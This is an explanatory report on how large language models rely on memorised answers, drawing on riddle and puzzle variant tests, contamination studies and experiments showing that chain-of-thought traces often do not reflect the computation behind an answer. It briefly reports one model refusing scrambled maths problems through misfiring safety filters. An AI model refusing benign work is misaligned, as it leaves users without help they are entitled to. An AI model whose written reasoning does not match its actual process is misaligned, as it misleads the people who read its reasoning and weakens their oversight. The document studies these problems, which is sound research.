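# Mistaking recalled reasoning for genuine reasoning in large language models: the risks in deployment

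## What recalled reasoning is and when it becomes a risk

A large language model is a computer program that produces text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. It can answer a question by working from the facts in the question or by reproducing an answer or argument from its training data. The results often look the same, which matters to people who use language models in medicine, finance, software or research, because a reproduced answer may not fit their case.

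"Recalled reasoning" is an answer or argument that depends on the model having met the problem, or one very like it, in training. "Genuine reasoning" is working that follows from the facts in the question, so the conclusion changes when the relevant facts change. Current models do both. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*). It is therefore more useful to ask how a model reached a particular conclusion than whether models can reason at all.

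An old riddle shows the difference between recalled and genuine reasoning. A cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days, and rides out on Friday. This is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", which removes the trick because Monday is three days after Friday. The study altered 30 riddles in this way and gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly and 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred human adults did better on the altered riddles, with 80.5% correct compared with 50.5% on the originals.

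### Training and testing a language model

Developers first train a model on a very large collection of text, repeatedly adjusting it to better predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The collection includes nothing added after a date called the training cutoff. Prediction is the only objective at this stage, and a model can improve at it either by learning how to do a sum or by memorizing the answer to a particular one.

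A reasoning model goes through further training, which teaches it to write a long stretch of step-by-step text before its answer. That text is the reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, describe how this worked for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model wrote several attempts at a question whose answer a program could check. The program scored each attempt on its final answer, and the training then made the successful attempts more likely. Nothing in that score depended on whether the steps in between were sound. (Researchers disagree about how far a trace reflects the process behind the answer.)

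Developers and researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The questions or their answers may already be in the training data, a problem called contamination. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a severe form, where the data contain the test items themselves or near-copies, from a milder one, where the data contain many examples of the same type of task. In the paper's hypothetical example, one model has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type and another has seen 10,000. The first model may need real multi-step work to solve its next problem, while the second can rely on something more like muscle memory.

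### Answers, arguments and procedures

A model may reproduce an answer without any reasoning. To answer one question in MMLU, a widely used benchmark, it must name the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, which is "appeal to ignorance". Recall is appropriate here because, as Nwadike and colleagues point out, a person who had never met the term could not normally derive it from the question either.

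A model may also reproduce a whole argument, which is harder to spot because an argument looks like evidence of thinking. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) gives the example of the job-interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates who were asked it had to work out an answer, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has read collections of interview questions. Recall doesn't make the answer worse, and its logic may be perfect, but the interviewer learns very little about how the candidate would handle a question that nobody has written up.

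Models also learn general procedures, such as the formula for the slope of a line through two points. A model that applies the formula to two new points has certainly taken the formula from its training data, but the answer depends on the points in the question and need not appear in any document. To investigate whether this is recall, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) examined training data in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They tested two models from the company Cohere, using 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones per model. For each question, they estimated how much each document in a sample of 5 million training documents had raised or lowered the probability of the text that the model produced.

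For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though some of those answers were elsewhere in the sample. However, for all 20 slope questions put to the larger model, the 100 most influential documents included code or mathematics showing how to calculate a slope. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, as one would expect if the model had taken a method from it rather than a result.

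Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach to these problems is "unlike retrieval". They acknowledge that they sampled only part of the training data, so they could have missed rare documents containing the answers, and that they studied easy mathematics that the models already did well. They also accept that a model can overfit to contaminated data when the same material appears often enough.

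Others would label the same behaviour differently, even if they agreed on all the facts about the slope formula. Nwadike and colleagues reserve the word "reasoning" for a search in which each step, and the decision to stop, depends on the results of earlier steps, which excludes a well-drilled routine. Kambhampati and colleagues describe the training of reasoning models as "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval", meaning that the model gradually learns to produce directly the solutions that once took many guesses and an outside checker.

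### A working definition

From here on, this report calls a conclusion recalled to the extent that it depends on earlier exposure and not on the facts supplied. This definition avoids some of that dispute. A correctly calculated slope for two new points counts as genuine reasoning, wherever the formula came from, while an explanation about a horse counts as recalled if the cowboy in the question leaves on Monday.

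*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) sets out a two-part test to go with the definition. If a small edit changes the meaning of a question, a reasoned answer should change, while a recalled one will tend to stay the same. If the question is reworded without changing its meaning, a reasoned answer should stay the same, but recall may fail. An altered-problem test applies this idea on a larger scale by comparing a model's accuracy on known problems and on changed versions of them. An unseen-material test uses events, problems or papers that cannot have appeared in the model's training data.

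The kind of mistake a model makes on an edited problem is better evidence of recalled reasoning than a single wrong answer, since models also misread and miscalculate. When the models in the riddle experiment got an altered riddle wrong, they had looked for a trick in 90.8% of cases, which is hard to explain as ordinary carelessness. Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

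The definition says "to the extent" because recalled reasoning is a matter of degree. The models used a trick interpretation on 82.7% of the genuine riddles and 49.7% of the altered ones, so the changed facts did affect them, but not nearly enough. The models did not always recall a particular answer. Sometimes they seem to have recalled a general procedure, which was to look for a trick in any question that resembled a riddle. A model can carry out such a procedure without error and still have chosen it for the wrong reason.

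(Two qualifications. None of the nine models wrote an extended reasoning trace in this experiment, so the figures say little about reasoning models working at full effort. And Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than the rest, with 91% accuracy over the two versions together.)

### The dispute over what models are doing

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, is the best-known advocate of the view that language models mostly retrieve. He calls this "approximate retrieval" because a language model doesn't return exact stored text, as a database does. It builds a likely continuation word by word from many sources, so it can produce new text without any principled reasoning. Kambhampati's group supported this view with puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks, in which they replaced the names of the objects and actions with unrelated ones but kept the logic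 the same. Conventional planning programs handle the change without trouble, but GPT-4's performance collapsed.

Later results weaken the strong version of the claim. On one set of 600 block puzzles, Kambhampati and colleagues report that GPT-4 solved 210 with the ordinary names and just one with the names disguised. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview solved 587 with the ordinary names and 317 with the disguised ones. That drop is still large, and it shows that o1-preview relied a good deal on the familiar names. But it could not have solved more than half of the disguised puzzles just by completing remembered sentences about blocks. Some of those solutions could still reflect contamination of its training data, since the group had been writing about disguised puzzles since 2023. In 2025 the group said "the jury is still out" on whether reasoning models get beyond approximate retrieval.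 By July 2026 Kambhampati was telling Quanta Magazine that the models are somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning, and closer to pattern matching.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute worries more broadly that models are right for the wrong reasons. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), she and her co-workers gave three reasoning models 480 puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The models received the grids as numbers that stood for colours, while people worked from images. OpenAI's o3, at its medium setting and without extra tools, produced the right grid 77.1% of the time, against 73% for people.

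The researchers also asked for the rule. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed finding the values that occur least often, sorting them by size, and returning the second smallest. That rule fits every example and gives the correct grid, but it relies on the numerical order of the colour codes, which are arbitrary labels. Mitchell reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her NeurIPS 2025 lecture, that when the grid was right, the models had stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, and people about 90%.

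A rule like Claude's is not strictly recall, because the model found a shortcut in the question itself. Mitchell's essay lists contamination, approximate retrieval and shortcuts as separate reasons why a benchmark score can overstate ability. The practical result is similar, though: the model answers correctly on the test, but there is no good reason to expect it to be right once the accidental pattern is gone.

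Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, cares less about the label. What people want, he told Quanta Magazine, is a system that can apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. His group built a test of exactly this. Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*, had a program generate new artificial grammars, and asked models whether a given string of symbols obeyed the rules. The grammars were new, so there was no stored answer to find. The models coped with small grammars and short strings, but on the larger ones every model fell close to chance, o3 included. Some even wrote less as the problems got harder, and drifted from carrying out a method to guessing. So a model can fail on new material without any false memory being involved: it has a suitable method and stops using it. (These were models from the spring of 2025, and current ones may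 well do better.)

Sébastien Bubeck, who works at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that the discussion should be about what models can do, which he finds more interesting and productive than explaining their successes away. He also dismissed the results of Apple's "Illusion of Thinking", a critical study from 2025, as the product of a training quirk that newer models do not share. Bubeck has an obvious interest in the matter, but his argument for focusing on what models can do is a good one for mathematics, because a correct proof is correct however the model produced it, and other people can check it. Mitchell makes a similar concession about AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein shapes, which is useful even though nobody knows exactly which statistical associations it relies on.

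The argument is much weaker where nobody can check the result before acting on it. Someone with a medical question or a financial forecast needs to know beforehand whether the model tends to get this sort of case wrong, and past results show that only if the past cases were like this one. Mechanism matters here because it helps to predict where the errors will occur. Linzen's standard of reliable application is probably the closest of the four to what such a person needs.

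### How a test score misleads

Suppose that a share f of the questions in some setting are familiar to the model, that its accuracy on familiar questions is a, and that its accuracy on new ones is b. Then:

expected accuracy = f·a + (1 − f)·b

Suppose a model's accuracy is a = 0.95 on familiar cases and b = 0.60 on unfamiliar ones. On a benchmark where 80% of the questions are familiar, it scores 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88. In a workplace where only 20% of the cases are familiar, the same model scores 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.67. The 21-point loss comes entirely from the different mix of cases, and equals the difference in familiar share (0.6) multiplied by the difference in accuracy (0.35).

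The score of 0.88 is not enough to show this, because a model with an accuracy of 0.88 on both familiar and new questions would get the same benchmark score and would keep that accuracy in the workplace. Telling the two models apart requires estimating a and b separately, which is the purpose of altered-problem and unseen-material tests. Someone who relies on the model as if its accuracy were 0.88, in a setting where it is 0.67, shows over-trust, which means relying on a model's conclusion more than its accuracy on that kind of case justifies.

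The formula also slightly understates the risk, because it treats all new cases alike. The riddle results suggest that a case that closely resembles a memorised one but differs in a single decisive fact can be harder for the model than a case unlike anything it has seen. If the model had no memory of the original riddle, nothing would pull its answer towards the horse.

### When recall does harm

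Most recall is harmless, and it is part of why people find language models useful. A model only needs to recall the height of Mount Everest, for example. On the genuine riddles, the models scored more than 30 points higher than people because they remembered answers that people mostly had to work out. Kambhampati, who is skeptical of claims about machine reasoning, says that seeing patterns in problems is valuable and that human mathematicians rely on it too.

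Recall does harm when the case differs from the remembered one in a way that changes the answer, the output does not show the difference, and no later check catches it. If the difference does not change the answer, the remembered answer is still correct. In the cowboy riddle, for example, the answer depends on the day he leaves but not on his hat.

Readers often can't tell from the output that an answer is wrong, because a model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. When Kambhampati and colleagues gave reasoning models planning problems that had no solution, the models confidently produced impossible plans and sometimes added elaborate, false justifications. A reader who could not test the plan would have found the justification reassuring.

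The remaining safeguard is a later check, which some settings have and others lack. A planning program can run through a proposed plan and reject it at the first illegal move, so a bad recollection wastes a few seconds. Kambhampati mentions buyers of machine-written travel guides who had no such program and found out that the plans did not work when they tried to use them. Asking the model to check its own answer is a poor substitute. In his group's experiments with models of the GPT-4 generation, self-checking made the results worse because the models accepted wrong solutions and rejected right ones.

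## Familiar puzzles with changed facts

Classic puzzles suit altered-problem tests well. Their solutions are all over the internet, so a model was very probably trained on them, and a researcher can often change the correct answer by changing a few words. Anyone can check the model's answer, unlike a diagnosis or a proof.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) collected 25 puzzles and wrote 149 variants by hand. Each variant has a different answer from the original, and the researchers tried to make the new questions as trivial as possible. They gave the variants to eleven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They call it "phantom recall" when a model confidently gives a remembered solution that no longer fits the puzzle.

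### Three ants and some hungry lions

One of the originals is a standard probability puzzle. Three ants stand at the corners of a triangle, and each chooses at random whether to walk clockwise or anticlockwise along the edges. What is the chance that two of them collide? Each ant has two choices, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely patterns. The ants avoid each other only if all three go the same way, which happens in two of the eight patterns, so the chance of a collision is 1 − 2/8 = 3/4.

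In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction". They all go the same way, so they can't collide head-on, and the answer is zero. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4.

The first step of their arguments gives each ant a choice of two directions, which does not match the question. The later steps, such as counting eight patterns and finding two of them safe, are correct, so a reader who checked only the calculation would find nothing wrong.

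One of the three models wrote that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", which is a fair guess, since nobody picks a fixed direction at random. The other two made the same substitution without mentioning it.

That excuse is less plausible for another variant. In the well-known version, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of armed killers and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years. He should choose the lions, because they will have starved to death. The variant changes three years to three days and puts the fire in a fireplace, which makes the first room the safest. All three companies' models still chose the lions, explaining that three days without food would leave the animals dead or too weak to hurt anyone.

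Lions can easily survive three days without eating. The variant is clumsily worded, and someone could argue about whether the fireplace is safe, but the claim about the lions is false on any reading. The model makes that claim because the old answer depends on it.

### How the eleven models scored

The table shows how many variants each model answered correctly. Closed models are available only through their developers' services, while anyone can download and run open models.

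| Model | Type | Correct out of 149 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Closed | 89 | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 87 | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 81 | 54.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Open | 74 | 49.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 72 | 48.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 69 | 46.3% |
| Phi 4 | Open | 48 | 32.2% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | Open | 46 | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 44 | 29.5% |
| InternLM | Open | 40 | 26.8% |
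| Mistral 7B | Open | 33 | 22.1% |

These scores are low for questions the researchers meant to be trivial, but it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from recall. The paper states that models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles and that people did much better than models on the variants, but it gives no figure for either. Its "human" accuracy scores come from people marking the models' answers, not from people solving the puzzles. Also, a few of the 25 originals were riddles that the team generated with ChatGPT and then edited, rather than classics.

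*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) pairs simple school-level problems in Chinese with versions that differ in one subtle but crucial condition. The set has 158 pairs in text and 57 with images. Leading models of the time often lost more than 60% of their accuracy on the changed versions.

Reasoning models did better in the Phantom Recall experiment than models that answer more directly. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o got wrong, and GPT-4o solved only three that o3 got wrong. The two models differ in other ways too, so the reasoning trace may not explain the whole difference. An answer's length alone did not indicate its quality. Qwen's wrong answers averaged 51 steps, and one had 179.

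Mukhopadhyay and colleagues looked for where the arguments broke down by splitting 50 answers from the open models into single steps and sorting the steps by whether the premise and the conclusion were sound. They then had GPT-4o sort the same steps, and its labels matched the human markers' 71% of the time. Between 46% and 51% of the steps were sound, and 25–35% reached a false conclusion, from either a true premise or a false one. In fewer than 6%, a false premise led to a true conclusion, and the rest only restated something.

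The most common kind of faulty premise was a true fact that did not support the conclusion (24–27%), followed by assumptions that the puzzle did not contain (21–23%) and distortions of what it did contain (18–22%). The ants' free choice of direction would fit either of the last two categories. None of the categories records whether a wrong answer was the old puzzle's answer, which would be the most useful figure, since a model can also make an unsupported assumption by misreading the new puzzle.

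The team also tried to prevent the errors with a stricter prompt. They told the model to read the problem twice, list the given facts, solve it step by step and check the result against the question. They also prohibited memorised solutions and "standard" interpretations, and allowed the model to reply that it could not solve the problem. Accuracy rose by between 4.7 points (LLaMA) and 10.1 points (InternLM) among the open models, and by roughly 10% among the closed ones. Qwen, the best of the open models, still got more than 40% of the variants wrong.

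The prompt may have helped by reducing the influence of the remembered solution, or simply by making clear to the models that the odd wording was deliberate.

### Two studies from Apple

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic*, the best-known altered-problem test in mathematics, in 2024. They changed the names and numbers in some problems from GSM8K, a public collection of 8,500 school mathematics problems, but kept the method of solution the same. In a summary of the results, Kutakh (2026, *Reasoning, Code, or Both*) reports that accuracy differed by up to 15% between the original and changed problems, and fell by up to 65% when the researchers added a clause that seemed relevant but was not.

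The first figure, for changed numbers, is more informative about recall than the more famous second figure, for an added irrelevant clause. A model that has memorised a problem's solution should do worse when only the numbers change, but an irrelevant clause could also confuse a model that had never seen the problem.

Apple's 2025 paper "The Illusion of Thinking" tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between pegs, and made the puzzles larger until accuracy fell to zero. Alex Lawsen pointed out in a published reply that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that a full list of moves for a tall tower was longer than the models could write. A tower of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767. A later replication by another group confirmed the fault in the river-crossing puzzles, but found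 that models still had trouble at around eight discs, or 255 moves, so the limit on length was not the whole explanation.

Even without those faults, the study would be weak evidence about recall. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, note that when a model fails on a more complex problem, it is hard to tell whether its method is fragile or it has reached a limit on capacity. A model could understand how to solve the Tower of Hanoi and still lose track of the disks on move 200.

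Bubeck says newer models no longer show the Apple result, which is plausible given how fast models have improved. If he is right, that would settle the argument about Tower of Hanoi puzzles with many disks. But it has little bearing on whether a model notices a changed fact in a familiar puzzle, such as lions that have been hungry for only three days.

### What newer models do

Kutakh repeated the GSM-Symbolic comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive Anthropic model, using 1,000 pairs of original and changed problems. When the model reasoned in ordinary language, it answered 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the changed versions correctly. It answered only the original correctly in 18 pairs and only the changed version correctly in 5.

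The small drop of 1.3 points may mean that the problem has nearly gone away for school mathematics. Kutakh also raises another possibility, that the model may have been trained on the "changed" versions as well, because the GSM-Symbolic problems were public before Haiku's training cutoff. Any altered-problem test gets weaker in this way once its questions are online.

*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2025) added irrelevant sentences to GSM8K problems without changing their facts. In a problem about Josh, who buys and repairs a house to sell at a profit, the added sentence gives the distance he runs in each sprint, 60 metres. Adding one irrelevant sentence containing a number lowered o3's accuracy from 97.4% to 95.7%. When irrelevant sentences outnumbered the original ones two to one, o3 still scored 93.9%, but Google's much smaller Gemma 2 2B fell from 63.5%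 to 12.0%.

In the same study, Sun and colleagues removed the final question from each problem, and models still gave the expected answer 20–40% of the time. They take this as a sign of memorised templates, and it may be, but the models could also have inferred the question from the remaining facts. If a problem gives the price of a house, the cost of the repairs and the rise in value, most people would guess that the question is about profit.

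Golikov and colleagues went further in changing how a problem looks while keeping its numbers, logic and answer the same. They scrambled the text of questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Their 13 methods included reversing the words, mixing two problems together letter by letter, and writing the text down and up the columns of a grid. In nearly every case, they gave the model the rule for unscrambling the text.

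GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Open models did much worse, with average losses of up to 54%, and some scored zero on particular kinds of scrambling. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged scrambled text as an attempt to get around them.

The good results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini show that these models do not depend on a problem's usual appearance, but they don't rule out recall. The problems come from public competitions in 2024 and 2025, so once a model has unscrambled the text, it can recall the solution as easily as it could from the original. The open models' failures are just as hard to interpret, since many of them came from trouble reading individual letters.

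So the newest models do well on these tests, in which either the required method or the whole problem stays the same. Most models did badly on the altered riddles of Fascendini and colleagues, which differ because the change makes the remembered answer wrong.

### Right once and right every time

Google DeepMind released a test of very easy questions in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents its 544 prompts, grouped into 136 families of four closely related questions. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

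The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96–98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. They scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer every question in a family correctly on every try. The top score under this stricter requirement was 92.4%, which Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between the scores for succeeding once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

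Ordinary slips are enough to produce this gap, so the gap alone doesn't show that a model is relying on recall. Suppose that a model is right 97% of the time, that its errors are independent, and that none of them come from recall. If it tries each of four questions four times, the chance that it gets all 16 attempts right is 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The best models did better than 61%, which suggests that their errors were concentrated in a limited number of families.

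The kinds of error also suggest that the models were not relying on recall. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers came from visual perception. More specifically, Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31% of wrong answers misjudged a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% miscounted objects. A model that counts five mugs instead of four has misread the picture rather than remembered a different one. The questions were also new, and the researchers have kept 432 of the 544 private.

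Some of the remaining errors could still involve recall. One category, with 52 prompts, tests instructions that require a model to suppress its natural output, and a habit learned in training might well override those instructions. The overall score doesn't measure how often that happens. Still, the score shows that a correct answer to one easy question is weaker evidence than a user might think that the model will get the next one right.

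### Whether a changed puzzle is a fair test

The main objection to altered-problem tests is that the change may make a puzzle harder, ambiguous, or so odd that a sensible reader would assume a typing error. A model could then fail without having recalled anything.

The best way to check whether altered puzzles are harder is to give both versions to people. In the riddle experiment by Fascendini and colleagues, people did better on the altered versions, so the changes made the riddles easier, at least for humans. Many of the Phantom Recall variants are plainly easier too. In one, a man must measure out four litres using jugs, one of which already contains exactly four litres. Changed numbers are more of a problem. As Golikov and colleagues point out, a model could fail because the arithmetic is harder and not because its method is wrong.

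de Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, found a way to hold the difficulty nearly constant. They asked models to do simple additions in a made-up code, in which a word or a string of letters stood for each digit and sign. In one version, the code for 34825 + 6071 = reads "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". A model that does the sum gets 40,896, and a model that falls for the wording answers "Paris". Other versions write the same sums in meaningless letters, random words or ordinary statements.

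The arithmetic is identical each time and the decoding is almost the same, so if a model does worse on the version that looks like a question, the familiar wording must be the main cause. The researchers found that meaningful wording could significantly reduce reasoning models' accuracy. They tested GPT-4o, o1 and two DeepSeek models, which are all old now, but the design would work just as well on a current model.

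Ambiguity is hard to exclude from altered puzzles. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reworded a puzzle whenever a model found an unintended but logically valid answer, and they rewrote 43 open-ended variants to narrow the range of possible answers. In one variant, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without getting its fur wet, and the intended explanation is that it is bald. In the narrower version, the model must say whether it is more likely that the dog is bald or that the river is frozen. Even so, the markers accepted only the intended answer, however plausible the alternative, so a few of the answers marked wrong may be reasonable.

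Sometimes the official answer is doubtful. One problem in Kutakh's experiment is about Pat, who has a flower bed 111 feet long. Her flowers grow 12 inches wide, she must leave 1.5 feet between plants, she already owns 17, and each new one costs $6. The official answer is $342, but Claude Haiku consistently gave about $162. Kutakh suggests that the model misunderstood the problem, but also that the problem may be flawed.

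The arithmetic favours the second explanation. The official answer comes from dividing 111 by 1.5 to get 74 plants, which ignores the width of the flowers. If there are 1.5 feet of empty space between one-foot flowers, exactly 45 fit in the bed, so Pat buys 28 and pays $168. Haiku's answer is slightly off, but it is much closer to this than the official answer is. Someone who looked only at the score would have counted nearly correct reasoning as a failure.

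The most serious objection to the ants puzzle is that a model may treat the changed fact as a typing error. The simplest remedy is to write variants that read naturally, such as one in which a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Monday. Tests on medical questions can also avoid this problem by removing the correct option from a multiple-choice list. Reading the model's argument as well as its answer helps too. In the lions puzzle, the models kept the figure of three days and gave a false account of what happens to lions. A model that treated the figure as a misprint could have written that three days was probably meant to be three years.

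For someone who relies on a model at work, it makes little difference whether the model recalled a familiar solution or corrected a supposed typing error. The unusual detail in a real case is often the one that matters, and a model that silently replaces it with the usual one will give the wrong answer either way. The model that stated its new reading of the ants puzzle gave the same wrong answer as the others, but its user had a chance to object.

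## What written reasoning shows and why people trust it

Anyone who read the models' answers to the lions puzzle could spot the mistake, because the text contained the false claim about starving lions. People often also want a reasoning trace to show how the model reached its answer, and whether it worked from the facts or remembered a solution. A trace can show this only if the text is connected to the computation that produced the answer, and several experiments suggest that the connection is weak.

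### Traces borrowed from other mazes

A commercial reasoning model can write dozens of pages of loosely worded English before it answers, and nobody can check every step. Kambhampati's group avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on a task with exact rules. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, in which the model must give a legal path from a start to a goal.

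The traces came from A*, a standard search program. A* gives each cell it might visit a score, f = g + h, where g is the number of steps from the start to that cell and h is the number of steps that would remain if there were no walls. It repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest score until it reaches the goal, and it logs each cell that it adds to its list or finishes with. Every line of the log has an exact meaning, so a checking program can replay a model's trace and reject it if, for example, it passes through a wall.

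The researchers trained some models on mazes and solutions alone. A second group also saw the correct log before each solution, and a third saw a log from a completely different maze. Each training set had 500,000 examples, and each test had 1,000 mazes.

| Type of maze | Text before the solution in training | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | – |
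| Without loops | Correct log | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Without loops | Log from another maze | 83.3% | 0% |
| With loops | Correct log | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| With loops | Log from another maze | 89.1% | 0% |

Training on irrelevant logs helped at least as much as training on correct ones. Models trained on the irrelevant logs never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given, yet they usually solved it. They must therefore have worked out the path in some way that the text did not show.

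Training on correct logs did not guarantee correct traces either. In a separate run, on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, only 51.8% of the correct paths came with a valid trace. The group also trained the models further, rewarding correct paths and ignoring the trace, which is roughly how developers train reasoning models. On mazes with loops, this raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct logs from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

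These are tiny models trained only on mazes, and a large model trained on English may make more use of what it writes. The group got largely consistent results with Qwen3 8B, an existing language model, but nobody outside the developer knows what was in its earlier training. The 97.7% in the table also shows that traces and answers can correspond closely on familiar material. So the experiment doesn't prove that traces are meaningless in general, but it does remove the common argument for trusting them that models must be following their traces because they answer better after writing them.

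The irrelevant logs may provide regularity. Accuracy fell when the researchers swapped only a small share of the logs, and it recovered as that share approached 100%. *Position* (2025), in which the same group argues against describing traces as thinking, suggests that a model may benefit from any consistent pattern it can fit.

### Rows of dots

Useless text might also help for a simpler reason. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so extra tokens let it do more calculation, whatever those tokens are. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested the extreme case in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* by replacing the written reasoning with a row of dots.

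The main task was to decide whether a list contains three numbers whose digits in each place add up to a multiple of ten. For example, 01, 73 and 36 qualify, because 0 + 7 + 3 = 10 and 1 + 3 + 6 = 10. With lists of twelve three-digit numbers, a small model answered 100% correctly when dots preceded its answer and 66% when it had to answer immediately, which was close to what guessing would score.

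The dots worked only when the model had trained on a mixture of dots and written solutions, and only when those solutions consisted of sums it could do in parallel. When each written step depended on the result of an earlier one, the model did not learn to use the dots. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, did no better with the dots than without them.

Larger models now benefit from meaningless filler text without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations and told it to answer without written working. Its accuracy rose from 31% to 61% when they put filler between the question and the answer. On other tasks, letters of the alphabet and counting sequences helped about as much as dots, but scrambled sequences helped less.

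A model could in principle use ordinary sentences the way it can use a row of dots, as space for a calculation that has little to do with what the sentences mean. Sentences are more troublesome because readers could mistake them for an account of that calculation, which nobody would do with dots.

### Which steps affect the answer

The maze and dot experiments show what is possible, but not how much of a normal trace a model uses. Zhao, Sun and colleagues measured this in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), using competition and school mathematics problems and reasoning models that anyone can download. They slightly changed the numbers in one step of a trace at a time, then made the model give its final answer immediately. If the model was using that step, the change should make its original answer less likely, or at least noticeably change its probability.

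They did this twice for each step, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps changed too. The second test is needed because a model might ignore a damaged step if the rest of the working already points to the answer. The step's score is the average size of the two effects:

score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose damaging a step lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.30 to 0.20 when they are also damaged. The step's score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.02 + 0.10) = 0.06. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less, which is an average change of at most half a percentage point.

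On MATH, a public collection of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were passages in which the model appeared to check its own work. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers in the steps before a correct check and asked the model for its answer again. The model gave the wrong answer despite the check.

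The researchers also tried deleting steps. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when they removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but its accuracy dropped quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. So the models did depend on part of what they wrote, but the useful steps are mixed in with decorative ones, and a reader can't tell them apart by looking.

"Decorative" may be too strong a word for some of these steps. A model can reasonably ignore a damaged calculation if it has redone the sum correctly from the question. Zhao and colleagues describe the score as an approximate probe, not a complete account of cause and effect.

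Recall could produce low scores as well. If a model remembers the answer to a problem in MATH, damaging its working may barely affect that answer, and nearly every step will look decorative. The same would happen with a problem the model can solve without writing anything. Comparing scores on old problems with scores on problems written after the training cutoff would be useful, since recall can explain low scores only on the old ones.

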